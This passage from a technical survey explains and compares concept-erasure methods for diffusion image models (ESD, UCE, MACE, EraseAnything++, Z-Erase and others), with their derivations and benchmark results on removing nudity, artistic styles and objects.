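| SLD, strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD, maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

They conclude that SLD suppresses inappropriate content better than a negative prompt, but only its two strongest settings do. The strongest has no waiting period and a threshold of 1, so it subtracts almost everywhere, and they acknowledge that it often behaves much like a negative prompt. They also estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of images, so the last figure may be close to the lowest this test could show.

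Image quality is harder to judge. FID got worse with each increase in SLD's strength, but in a user study, about 60% to 64% of ratings judged SLD's images at least as good as the originals. Schramowski and colleagues interpret this as a slight preference for SLD. The figures don't support that interpretation because they include ties, but they do suggest that any loss of quality is small.

### Training the subtraction into the weights

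Anyone who runs SLD on their own computer can delete the safety term. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a model whose weights a developer could publish safely, so they trained a similar subtraction into the denoiser. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), starts from the distribution that the edited model should have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

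Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $c$ for the concept. An image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets how strong this effect is. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

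A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, with a factor that depends only on the time. The same arithmetic therefore gives a training target for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

The right side is the guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$. At each training step, the model being trained partly denoises an image from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise once with the name and once without it, and the formula combines these two predictions into the target for the model being trained. ESD needs only the name, because the model generates its own training images. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still describes ESD by this loss.

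In the earlier example, "van Gogh" gave (0.2, 1). With $\eta=1$, ESD trains the model to give (−0.2, −1) for the same words. An ordinary prompt with his name then moves the image away from his style, and a user can't switch this off in the sampler because the change is in the model's weights.

### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues choose which layers to train based on the kind of concept they want to remove. For artistic styles, they train only the cross-attention layers, a version they call ESD-x. These layers respond to the words in the prompt, so the edit takes effect mainly when a prompt names the artist. For nudity and objects, they use ESD-u, which trains all the other layers of the U-Net. They had found that self-attention contributes the features of a car even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". A prompt can also lead to nudity without mentioning it, so they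 wanted an edit that doesn't depend on particular words. When they used ESD-u on van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from other painters' pictures.

In a test of ESD-x, 13 people looked at five works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same person. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85, works by a similar artist 3.16, and pictures from the original model 3.21. The average fell to 2.22 with the artist's name as a negative prompt, 2.00 with SLD and 1.12 with ESD-x. The test covers only five artists, but the ESD-x score is well below the others and close to the minimum. The negative-prompt test put the artist's name in both the prompt and the negative prompt, where the subtraction is weakest.

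For nudity, ESD-u with $\eta=1$ reduced the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of its training data, still produced 417. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 and then to 10 increased the share of nudity that ESD-u removed from 83% to 88% and then 92%, but the drop in accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% and then 34%.

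Objects were harder to remove. A classifier recognised the target in 78.2% of images before ESD-u and 12.6% after, averaged over ten classes such as "golf ball" and "French horn". For churches, the rate fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model often removed the crosses but kept the building.

Later papers disagree about whether removing nudity requires ESD-u. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) supports the original choice, since training the other layers removed nudity considerably better than training cross-attention at every detector threshold. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that the problem is the training target. Training cross-attention alone with SDD, which makes the concept's prediction match the one for an empty prompt, left much less nudity than ESD-x did. The paper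 suggests that aiming at a negatively guided prediction may work badly for something as widespread as nudity.

Both results can be correct. A better target may make cross-attention training more effective, while training other layers could still affect content that the prompt doesn't mention. Settling the question would require training each set of layers with each target.

### Replacing the target with an anchor

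ESD specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) objects that ESD tends to turn the target into something unrelated, and *CRCE* (2025) adds that it ignores how concepts relate to one another. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as ESD, introduced Concept Ablation. In this method, the user chooses an anchor concept for the model to draw instead, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat or "painting" for a van Gogh painting.

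To remove Grumpy Cat, they have a chatbot write 200 prompts about cats and generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then change "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and train the denoiser to respond to the new prompt as it does to the old one. Their starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the Gaussian steps of a diffusion model, minimising it amounts to minimising the distance between two noise predictions:

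$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[w_t\,\big\|\,\text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}})\big) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the time. The stop gradient, $\text{sg}$, means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so the target moves towards the anchor. Editing the target could still damage the anchor, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues also train on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat prompts.

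If "painting" gives (0.1, 0.1), Concept Ablation trains "van Gogh" to give (0.1, 0.1), while ESD trains it to give (−0.2, −1). After Concept Ablation, a prompt for olive trees in his style should produce an ordinary painting of olive trees. The choice of anchor, here "painting", is fairly flexible, since both "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" worked as anchors for removing Grumpy Cat.

The method takes about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues compared training the cross-attention keys and values, the text embedding of the name, and the whole U-Net. Changing only the embedding worked well, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the target back. Changing the keys and values was more robust. For training pictures that the model had memorised, changing the whole U-Net worked best. Across eight such pictures, the share of near copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

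Prompts that don't name an artist can also produce his work. After an edit removed van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting of that name. A further edit could remove the title, but an engineer has to know about each such prompt to remove it.

### Moving attention away from the name

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, leave the noise prediction out of the training loss altogether. They take a few pictures of the target, add noise to them, run the denoiser with a prompt that names the target, and record how much attention the image positions give to the name. Training then minimises

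$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k\in C}\big\|a_k^{(\ell)}\big\|^2$$

where $C$ is the set of the target's tokens and $a_k^{(\ell)}$ holds the attention that all image positions give to token $k$ in cross-attention layer $\ell$. About 35 training steps are enough for some targets, such as Elon Musk, which takes about 30 seconds.

Because the attention weights for each position sum to one, any weight that the name loses goes to other tokens. Suppose again that "picture" scores 1 and "van Gogh" scores 2, so that the name has 73% of the weight. If training lowers the name's score to −3, its share falls to

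$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{1}+e^{-3}} = \frac{0.05}{2.77} = 0.02$$

and "picture" gets the other 98%. The rest of the prompt therefore determines what replaces the target. This can reveal parts of a prompt that a dominant concept had overshadowed, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues present as a further use of the method. It also means that the loss provides no control over the replacement. The name's value vector isn't part of the loss either, and any tokens outside $C$ that carry information about the target may receive more attention than before.

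### Solving for new key and value matrices

The methods above all need training or extra work during sampling. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which calculates the new weights directly in less than a minute. UCE changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers, whose text inputs stay the same throughout sampling.

Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices and $W$ its replacement. UCE takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit, with vectors $c_i$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, with vectors $c_j$. (The vectors are columns here, so the matrix stands on the left.) Each edited concept has a desired output $v_i^*$, which is what the original matrix gives for the anchor. For a painter the anchor may be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. If a name has several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the name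 to the last token of the anchor. The new matrix should minimise

$$L(W) = \sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

The loss is quadratic in $W$, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_{i\in E}2\,(Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}2\,(Wc_j - W_0c_j)\,c_j^\top = 0$$

Dividing by 2 and collecting the terms with $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big) = \sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top$$

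and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the answer:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The target is (1, 0), and the edit should send it to (0, 1), the anchor. The anchor itself should stay at (0, 1). The two brackets are then

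$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse of the identity is the identity, so the left matrix is already the solution. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and keeps (0, 1), exactly as required. Now apply it to a neighbour that is on neither list, such as another painter with the vector (0.8, 0.6):

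$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The neighbour has lost everything it shared with the target. Its vector now points exactly in the anchor's direction and is 40% longer than before.

We can add the neighbour to the list of concepts to preserve and solve the equation again. The new matrix sends the neighbour to (0.4, 1.0), which is closer to its original position. But it sends the target only to (0.32, 0.68), so part of the target survives, and it moves the anchor to (0.24, 0.76). In two dimensions, the matrix can't meet all three requirements at once. CLIP's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a matrix can meet many more requirements, but concepts with similar vectors still interfere with each other in the same way.

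The inverse exists only if the vectors on the two lists span all 768 dimensions, which short lists can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term for each coordinate axis. This in effect adds $\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$ to the loss, the same general penalty that Diff-QuickFix uses in the text encoder. With $\lambda=0.5$ in the original example, the edited matrix maps the target to (0.33, 0.67) and the unlisted neighbour to (0.27, 1.13). The penalty protects every direction a little and makes the removal less complete. *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps the same three kinds of term but replaces the one-step solution with repeated updates that leave many entries of the matrix at zero.

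Gandikota and colleagues measured how many artists UCE can remove by taking 1,000 of them, removing some and preserving the rest.

| Artists removed | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | none |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

After UCE removes the styles of up to 100 artists, the model's pictures still match their captions about as well as before, though many change in detail. Removing 500 badly damages the model. These scores measure only what the model can still do, not how completely UCE removed each of the 100 styles.

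The results for objects look better than the two-dimensional example would suggest. UCE reduced recognition of the target from 78.2% to 2.6%, while recognition of the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the preservation list was empty. ESD-u left the target at 12.6% and the others at 63.2%. But churches, golf balls and French horns aren't close neighbours. Artists are, and Gandikota and colleagues needed to preserve about 500 of them to remove ten with almost no effect on the others. Upman et al. describe this dependence on an explicit list or penalty as a limitation of closed-form edits.

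For nudity, UCE performed about as well as ESD-x but less well than ESD-u. It reduced the number of flagged I2P images by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The original test of ESD-u reported an 83% reduction with the same prompts and detector, so these percentages clearly depend on details of the procedure. A score for "ESD" in a recent table likewise applies only to the version tested. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, whereas *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses 200 steps at $10^{-4}$.

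### Removing many concepts with MACE

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the closed-form edit to as many as 100 concepts. Lu and colleagues write that earlier methods usually handle fewer than five at once. UCE's results with 100 artists seem to contradict this, but Lu and colleagues apply a stricter standard: synonyms must also fail to produce the target, and the model must still be able to generate people who share a name with it.

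MACE begins with the words around the target. In "a photo of an airplane in the clouds", CLIP's attention can pass information about the airplane to the words after it. MACE takes the vectors of these surrounding words and solves an equation like UCE's, so that their keys and values become what they would have been if the prompt had said "sky" instead of "airplane". This first step does not include the vectors for "airplane" itself.

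To remove what remains at the target's own tokens, Lu and colleagues train a separate LoRA module for each concept. They generate eight pictures of the target and use a segmentation program to mark where it appears. The module then learns to reduce the attention to the target's tokens inside the marked area:

$$L = \sum_{i\in C}\sum_{\ell}\big\|A_i^{(\ell)}\odot M\big\|^2$$

Here $A_i^{(\ell)}$ is the attention map for token $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the marked area. This is close to Forget-Me-Not's loss, but it applies only where the target appears in the image.

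MACE also trains mostly on timesteps between 200 and 400, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. Early in sampling, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is a vague face that could equally become Paul Wesley, another actor. A change then could affect everyone called Paul, so MACE intervenes mainly after the identity has started to emerge. Lu and colleagues note that this helps most when many of the targets share words with other names, and only slightly when they don't.

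The modules then have to become one model. In a plain average of 100 modules, each contributes only 1% of the change it was trained to make. MACE instead looks for a single matrix $W$ that reproduces each module's effect on that module's own concept:

$$\min_W\;\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j}\big\|We_{ij} - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\big\|^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{k}\big\|We_k - W_0e_k\big\|^2$$

The matrix $W'$ comes from the first stage, $\Delta W_i$ is the change from module $i$, the $e_{ij}$ are text vectors for concept $i$, and the $e_k$ are vectors to preserve. The problem has the same form as UCE's, so it also has an exact solution. Two concepts with very similar vectors can still conflict, because a single matrix can't map nearly identical inputs to very different outputs.

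*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) credits MACE with removing up to 100 concepts at once, but describes it as resource-intensive because each concept needs its own LoRA. The paper uses UCE as a baseline instead, partly because UCE needs no retraining.

### Two assumptions behind the weight edits

Most of these weight edits rely on text entering the denoiser through separate matrices. UCE and MACE change only $W_K$ and $W_V$, and ESD-x and the usual version of Concept Ablation also change only cross-attention weights. UCE and MACE also rely on the target being in token vectors that can be identified in advance, since their equations require a list of these vectors. Forget-Me-Not requires the target's tokens too, because its loss measures the attention to them.

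| Method | Needs separate matrices for the text | Needs to know which tokens hold the target |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt, SLD | No | No |
| ESD-x, Concept Ablation on keys and values | Yes | No |
| ESD-u | No | No |
| Forget-Me-Not | Needs cross-attention layers | Yes |
| UCE | Yes | Yes, the last token of the name |
| MACE | Yes | Yes, the name and the words around it |

The methods with "No" in both columns work with whole predictions, so their formulas don't refer to specific layers or tokens. The others need changes before they can run on a transformer. For example, *MOSAIC* (2026) applies MACE's fusion rule to the transformer's linear layers.

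Stable Diffusion's U-Net satisfies the assumption about matrices by design, but the one about tokens only in part. Lu and colleagues took a prompt for a puppy and replaced the vector at "puppy" with the end token's vector. The model still drew a puppy, so an edit that covers only the word "puppy" could leave enough information in other tokens' vectors for the model to draw one. The test doesn't measure how much the end token contributes from its usual position, because Lu and colleagues moved its vector to the noun's position. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with Snoopy and nudity suggest that the assumption about tokens holds fairly well for things with their own names and less well for content that a prompt can produce without naming it.

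## Carrying removal methods over to diffusion transformers

FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and Z-Image lack the cross-attention layers that most U-Net weight edits change. Adapted versions of those edits usually remove less than the originals or do more damage, so since 2025 researchers have also designed methods specifically for transformers, some of which leave the weights unchanged.

### What breaks

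UCE, MACE and ESD-x change cross-attention weights, which these models don't have. In dual-stream blocks, an engineer can edit the separate text matrices instead. But UCE's equation needs a fixed list of the vectors that stand for "van Gogh", and FLUX.1 has no such list after the first block because the text vectors change with the image. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods moved to these transformers often remove a concept only partly.

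They also tried a cruder approach that needs no matrices. Every column of the attention matrix belongs to one token, so setting the column for "soccer" to zero stops all other tokens from attending to it. This removed the concept from FLUX.1's pictures, but it came back when the prompt said "soccerrs". A misspelt word produces different word pieces, so the program no longer finds the token to zero out, but the text encoder still recognises the word.

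Jiang and colleagues found the same weakness in Z-Image and measured it on 285 prompts for nudity. Zeroing the columns reduced the success rate of the plain prompts from 83% to 22%. With attack prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the rate fell only from 93% to 83%.

The text encoder causes a separate problem, because many removal methods need to know which vectors carry the target concept or which other concepts are close to it. The masking tests by Zhou and colleagues suggested that T5 spreads a concept over the whole sequence, so picking out the vector at the concept's name may not be enough. T5's vectors are also a poor guide to related concepts. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words with vectors most similar to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl", whereas GPT-4o suggested "bare", "naked" and "unclothed".

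T5 may still represent what "nude" means. Its training requires a decoder to recover missing words from the vectors, and nothing in this task makes synonyms similar by cosine. But a method that uses cosine similarity to choose which concepts to protect will choose badly. Searching through T5's vectors also takes a lot of computation, because a prompt takes up 256 × 4,096 numbers in Fan and colleagues' setup, about 18 times as many as CLIP's 77 × 768.

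Single-stream models add the problem of shared weights. Suppose an engineer adds a change $\Delta W$ to a key matrix so that the name gets a different key. With image tokens $X_I$ and text tokens $X_T$ in one sequence, the new keys are

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_I \\ X_T \end{bmatrix}(W+\Delta W) = \begin{bmatrix} X_IW + X_I\,\Delta W \\ X_TW + X_T\,\Delta W \end{bmatrix}$$

The engineer wants the change in the lower row, but the same $\Delta W$ also changes the key of every image token. Jiang and colleagues trained Z-Image Turbo, the fast version of Z-Image, directly with ESD and with EraseAnything, a method for FLUX.1. The generated images turned into noise regardless of which layers they trained.

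### How much the older methods lose

Zhou and colleagues ran several methods on three image models with the same prompts and the same nudity detector, so their figures can be compared across architectures. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced detections on I2P, calculated from their totals. Uni-AdaVD is their own method.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
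|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80 | 18 | 45 |
| Concept Ablation | 34 | 19 | 40 |
| UCE | 86 | 65 | 63 |
| EraseAnything | not tested | 73 | 89 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 94 | 68 | 83 |

ESD lost the most effect in the move to diffusion transformers. UCE kept much of its effect, which is surprising because its equation depends most directly on fixed text vectors. Concept Ablation was already weak at removing nudity in the U-Net.

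These figures reflect how each method was adapted as well as the method itself. In Fan and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1, ESD-x reduced the number of exposed body parts by 16% and ESD-u by 48%, so the result depends heavily on which layers are trained.

The two groups also disagree about how much UCE damages the model. Fan and colleagues report a severe drop in the CLIP score on ordinary captions, from 30.87 to 24.56. Zhou and colleagues report a drop from 26.75 to only 26.09, and their adapted UCE scored slightly higher than EraseAnything. The absolute scores aren't comparable, but the drops differ so much that the two groups must have adapted UCE differently or used very different settings. FLUX.1's architecture alone can't explain the damage that Fan and colleagues found.

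Results that appear in several papers may also come from a single experiment. In their paper on Differential Vector Erasure, Zhang and colleagues take most of their FLUX.1 figures for older methods from the original EraseAnything paper, so their table doesn't independently confirm those figures.

### EraseAnything and EraseAnything++

EraseAnything (2025) was the first version of Fan and colleagues' method for FLUX.1. Its successor, EraseAnything++ (March 2026), balances removal against retention in a new way. Both train LoRA modules, which are small additions to a weight matrix. In EraseAnything++, the modules change only the matrices that produce queries and keys for the text tokens in the dual-stream blocks, so the 38 single-stream blocks keep their weights. The modules amount to less than 0.01% of the model's parameters.

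This choice is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' swap test, in which exchanging the keys of two similar prompts changed little. Training can push the key at "nude" much further than that swap did, until image positions give the word almost no weight. Changing the text queries also alters the information each text token receives from the rest of the sequence, so the text values in later blocks change even though the value matrices stay the same.

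The training combines several losses. One is ESD's, with velocities in place of noise predictions and $\eta=2$, so the target's name should move the picture away from the target. Another adds up the attention that goes to the target's tokens, $C$:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k\in C}\sum_{j} A_{jk}$$

where $A_{jk}$ is the attention from position $j$ to token $k$. This resembles the loss in Forget-Me-Not. Since the training could otherwise just teach the model to ignore, say, the third token, Fan and colleagues shuffle the words of the prompt during training.

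For retention, one loss keeps the velocity for unrelated prompts close to what the original model predicts. If the target is "nude", for example, the model should still respond normally to "girl". A further loss addresses the problem of choosing related and unrelated words without relying on T5's similarities. A dictionary program supplies a synonym such as "naked", and GPT-4o picks three unrelated concepts that could take the target's place in the prompt. The method puts each word into the prompt in turn and records the attention features it produces early in sampling. With $F^{e}$ for the target's features, $F^{\text{syn}}$ for the synonym's and $F^{i}$ for those of the unrelated concepts, the loss that matches Fan and colleagues' description is

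$$L_{\text{rsc}} = \log\frac{\exp(F^{e}\cdot F^{\text{syn}}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{3}\exp(F^{e}\cdot F^{i}/\tau)}$$

Minimising it makes "nude" behave less like "naked" and more like the unrelated words. (The published formula has the fraction upside down, so minimising that version would have the opposite effect.) The constant $\tau$ is 0.07.

Tests with parts of this loss left out suggest that the synonyms strengthen removal, while the unrelated concepts help keep images faithful to their prompts. Without the synonyms, the number of exposed body parts on I2P rose from 182 to 251. Without the unrelated concepts, it was almost unchanged at 181, but the CLIP score fell from 30.35 to 29.54. Replacing GPT-4o's choices with random nouns gave a CLIP score of 29.81, so it helps to choose words that make sense in the prompt.

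### Limiting the damage at each step

Training to remove a concept and training to retain the others often change the weights in opposite directions. The original EraseAnything treats this as a two-level problem, nesting training for one goal inside training for the other. EraseAnything++ instead limits how much harm each training step may do.

Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the removal loss and $g_p$ the gradient of the retention loss. A training step changes the weights by $-\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d$ is the direction to be chosen. For small steps, the retention loss then rises by about $-\alpha\,g_p\cdot d$. EraseAnything++ looks for

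$$\max_d\; g_e\cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_p\cdot d \ge -\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ keeps the rise in each step to about $\alpha\varepsilon$. Without the constraint, the best direction is $g_e$ itself, which is ordinary gradient descent. With it, the solution is

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-g_p\cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2}\right)$$

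For example, let $g_e = (3, -2)$, $g_p = (0, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Then $g_p\cdot g_e = -2$, so following $g_e$ would damage other content. The formula gives $\lambda = 1.95$ and $d = (3, -0.05)$. The step keeps the harmless first component of $g_e$ and shrinks the harmful second component from $-2$ to $-0.05$.

Computing both gradients separately would double the cost of training. Fan and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ according to how the retention loss $L_p$ changed in a step:

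$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda - \beta\left[\frac{L_p^{\text{before}} - L_p^{\text{after}}}{\alpha} + \varepsilon\right]\right)$$

If the loss rose by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ increases and the next step gives more weight to retention. With their settings, $\alpha\varepsilon$ is only 0.00005, and they train on one example at a time. Unless the method computes both losses on the same example with the same noise, the change in loss will mostly depend on which example came up. The rule may therefore work more as a slow automatic adjustment than as a strict cap on each step.

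Fan and colleagues compared this approach with fixed weights by removing 50 celebrities and keeping another 50. They used CLIP to measure how closely the images matched the celebrities' names. With the constraint, similarity was 20.1 for the removed group and 28.2 for the others. A fixed retention weight of 0.1 gave 18.5 and 22.5, which damaged both groups, and a weight of 10 gave 28.6 and 28.9, which removed almost nothing. The constraint works better than either extreme, but they report no results for weights in between, and a fixed weight of about 1 might have come close to it.

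On FLUX.1, the results for nudity were as follows.

| Method | Exposed body parts on I2P | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FLUX.1 | 605 | 30.87 | 21.32 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 28.44 | 23.08 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 28.07 | 22.48 |
| Concept Ablation | 344 | 29.05 | 22.66 |
| UCE | 173 | 24.56 | 30.71 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 30.24 | 21.75 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 30.35 | 21.67 |

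EraseAnything++ combines strong removal with almost unchanged scores on ordinary captions, though it improves only slightly on the first version. The difference from ESD is clearer in a test of removing 100 artists while keeping 100 others. With ESD-u, CLIP similarity was 19.66 for the removed artists and 19.55 for the kept ones, so it was not selective at all. With EraseAnything++, similarity was 20.71 for the removed artists and 27.32 for the kept ones.

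EraseAnything++ doesn't hold up as well under attack. In Fan and colleagues' own figures, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 22.9% of the time against it and 11.0% against ESD-x, which contradicts their claim that EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rates in all their tests. ReFlux, an attack designed for this kind of transformer, succeeded 86.2% of the time against EraseAnything++, about as often as against ESD-x and MACE.

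### Z-Erase

Jiang and colleagues belong to the same research group and use the same constrained training for Z-Erase, their method for single-stream models. To avoid the collapse into noise, they apply the weight change only to text tokens. Let $H$ be the sequence of all tokens, with $n_I$ image tokens followed by $n_T$ text tokens, and let $S_T$ be a diagonal matrix with zeros for the image tokens and ones for the text tokens. The masked update is

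$$H' = HW + S_T H\,\Delta W$$

or, written out for the two kinds of token,

$$X_I' = X_I W, \qquad X_T' = X_T\,(W + \Delta W)$$

They do this for the query, key and value matrices. Each image token's own query, key and value therefore stay the same within one layer. The picture can still change because image tokens attend to the altered text keys and values. The method effectively gives a single-stream model separate text weights, as in a dual-stream model, but stores only the small difference between the text and image weights.

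Anyone who publishes a model edited with Z-Erase has to include the original weight matrix $W$, because the model still applies $W$ to the image tokens. Engineers therefore can't add the finished LoRA module to $W$ and ship only the sum, as they usually can. A user who deletes the masked part gets the unedited model back, so Z-Erase is better suited to services where the provider runs the model than to models that people download.

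The removal losses are those of EraseAnything++, with the ESD target and the attention term. The retention loss compares the edited model's velocity with the original's for an empty prompt and for chosen retention concepts. The two models are identical before training, so this loss starts at zero. According to Jiang and colleagues' analysis, it should be at most about $M\alpha\varepsilon$ after $M$ steps. For nudity, with 1,000 steps and both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, this limit is 0.001. The limit relies on the same approximate rule for $\lambda$ and applies only to the concepts in the retention set, so it doesn't guarantee anything about prompts the training never used.

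With the masked update, Jiang and colleagues could run the older methods on Z-Image Turbo too. The results for nudity and violence are below, with CLIP and FID scores from the nudity test.

| Method, with masked updates | Exposed body parts | Violent images | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Z-Image Turbo | 649 | 1,086 | 31.47 | 26.33 |
| ESD-x | 381 | 777 | 27.65 | 31.44 |
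| ESD-u | 362 | 668 | 27.13 | 31.96 |
| Concept Ablation | 333 | 402 | 29.05 | 29.30 |
| UCE | 157 | 561 | 21.66 | 38.38 |
| MACE | 199 | 382 | 30.48 | 28.75 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | not given | 31.10 | 26.63 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 324 | 31.25 | 26.46 |

UCE removed slightly more nudity than Z-Erase, but its CLIP score shows that the model no longer followed ordinary prompts well. MACE removed more nudity than EraseAnything, although it was made for U-Nets. The masked update prevents the collapse in all these cases, but it doesn't make every method effective.

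The attention term contributes a good deal to Z-Erase's result. Without it, 235 exposed body parts remained, compared with 161 with it. Leaving out the retention loss reduced the number to 148, but the CLIP score fell to 29.12.

Z-Erase also worked on HunyuanImage-3.0, another single-stream model. It reduced the number of exposed body parts from 628 to 145, while EraseAnything left 231. Z-Erase lowered the CLIP score only from 31.2 to 30.8.

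Z-Erase is much less convincing for ordinary objects. Jiang and colleagues removed ten of them, such as churches, cars and cats, and again measured CLIP similarity. They call the scores classification accuracies, but their size suggests CLIP scores. On Z-Image, similarity to the removed object fell only from 24.7 to 23.1, while similarity for other concepts fell from 32.1 to 28.9, so other content lost more than the target did. They summarise each method by subtracting the removed object's score from the score for other concepts. They report 7.4 for Z-Erase, but their numbers give 5.8, slightly below ESD-u's 6.0.

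DiT-Localization, a rival method, did far better on these objects. It finds the layers that respond most to the target and blanks the text embedding there, which left similarities of 17.5 for the target and 28.7 for the rest. But it hardly worked on artistic styles, where similarity for the target style fell only from 33.6 to 31.2. Z-Erase reduced that score to 26.1, while the score for other styles fell only from 27.6 to 26.9. No method in this comparison handled both objects and styles well.

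### Correcting the velocity

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) avoids all three obstacles because it works only with the denoiser's output. It can be applied without knowing which layers the model has, which tokens carry the target or which weights process text. Safe Latent Diffusion also works this way, but DVE adds an anchor concept to specify what the picture should move towards.

At each sampling step, DVE runs the denoiser three times on the same noisy latent, with the user's prompt, the target and the anchor. To remove van Gogh's style, the target prompt is "a painting by Van Gogh" and the anchor is "a painting". Let $u$ be the velocity from noise towards the picture, the reverse of the $v$ used in earlier sections. DVE takes the direction from the target to the anchor and measures how far the user's velocity points along it:

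$$\hat\delta = \frac{u_{\text{anchor}} - u_{\text{target}}}{\|u_{\text{anchor}} - u_{\text{target}}\|}, \qquad s = u_{\text{user}}\cdot\hat\delta$$

Here $s$ is a projection, not a guidance scale. A strongly negative $s$ means that the user's prompt is leading towards the target. DVE then computes

$$u_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{user}} + \gamma\,(\tau - s)\,\hat\delta & \text{if } s < \tau\\ u_{\text{user}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

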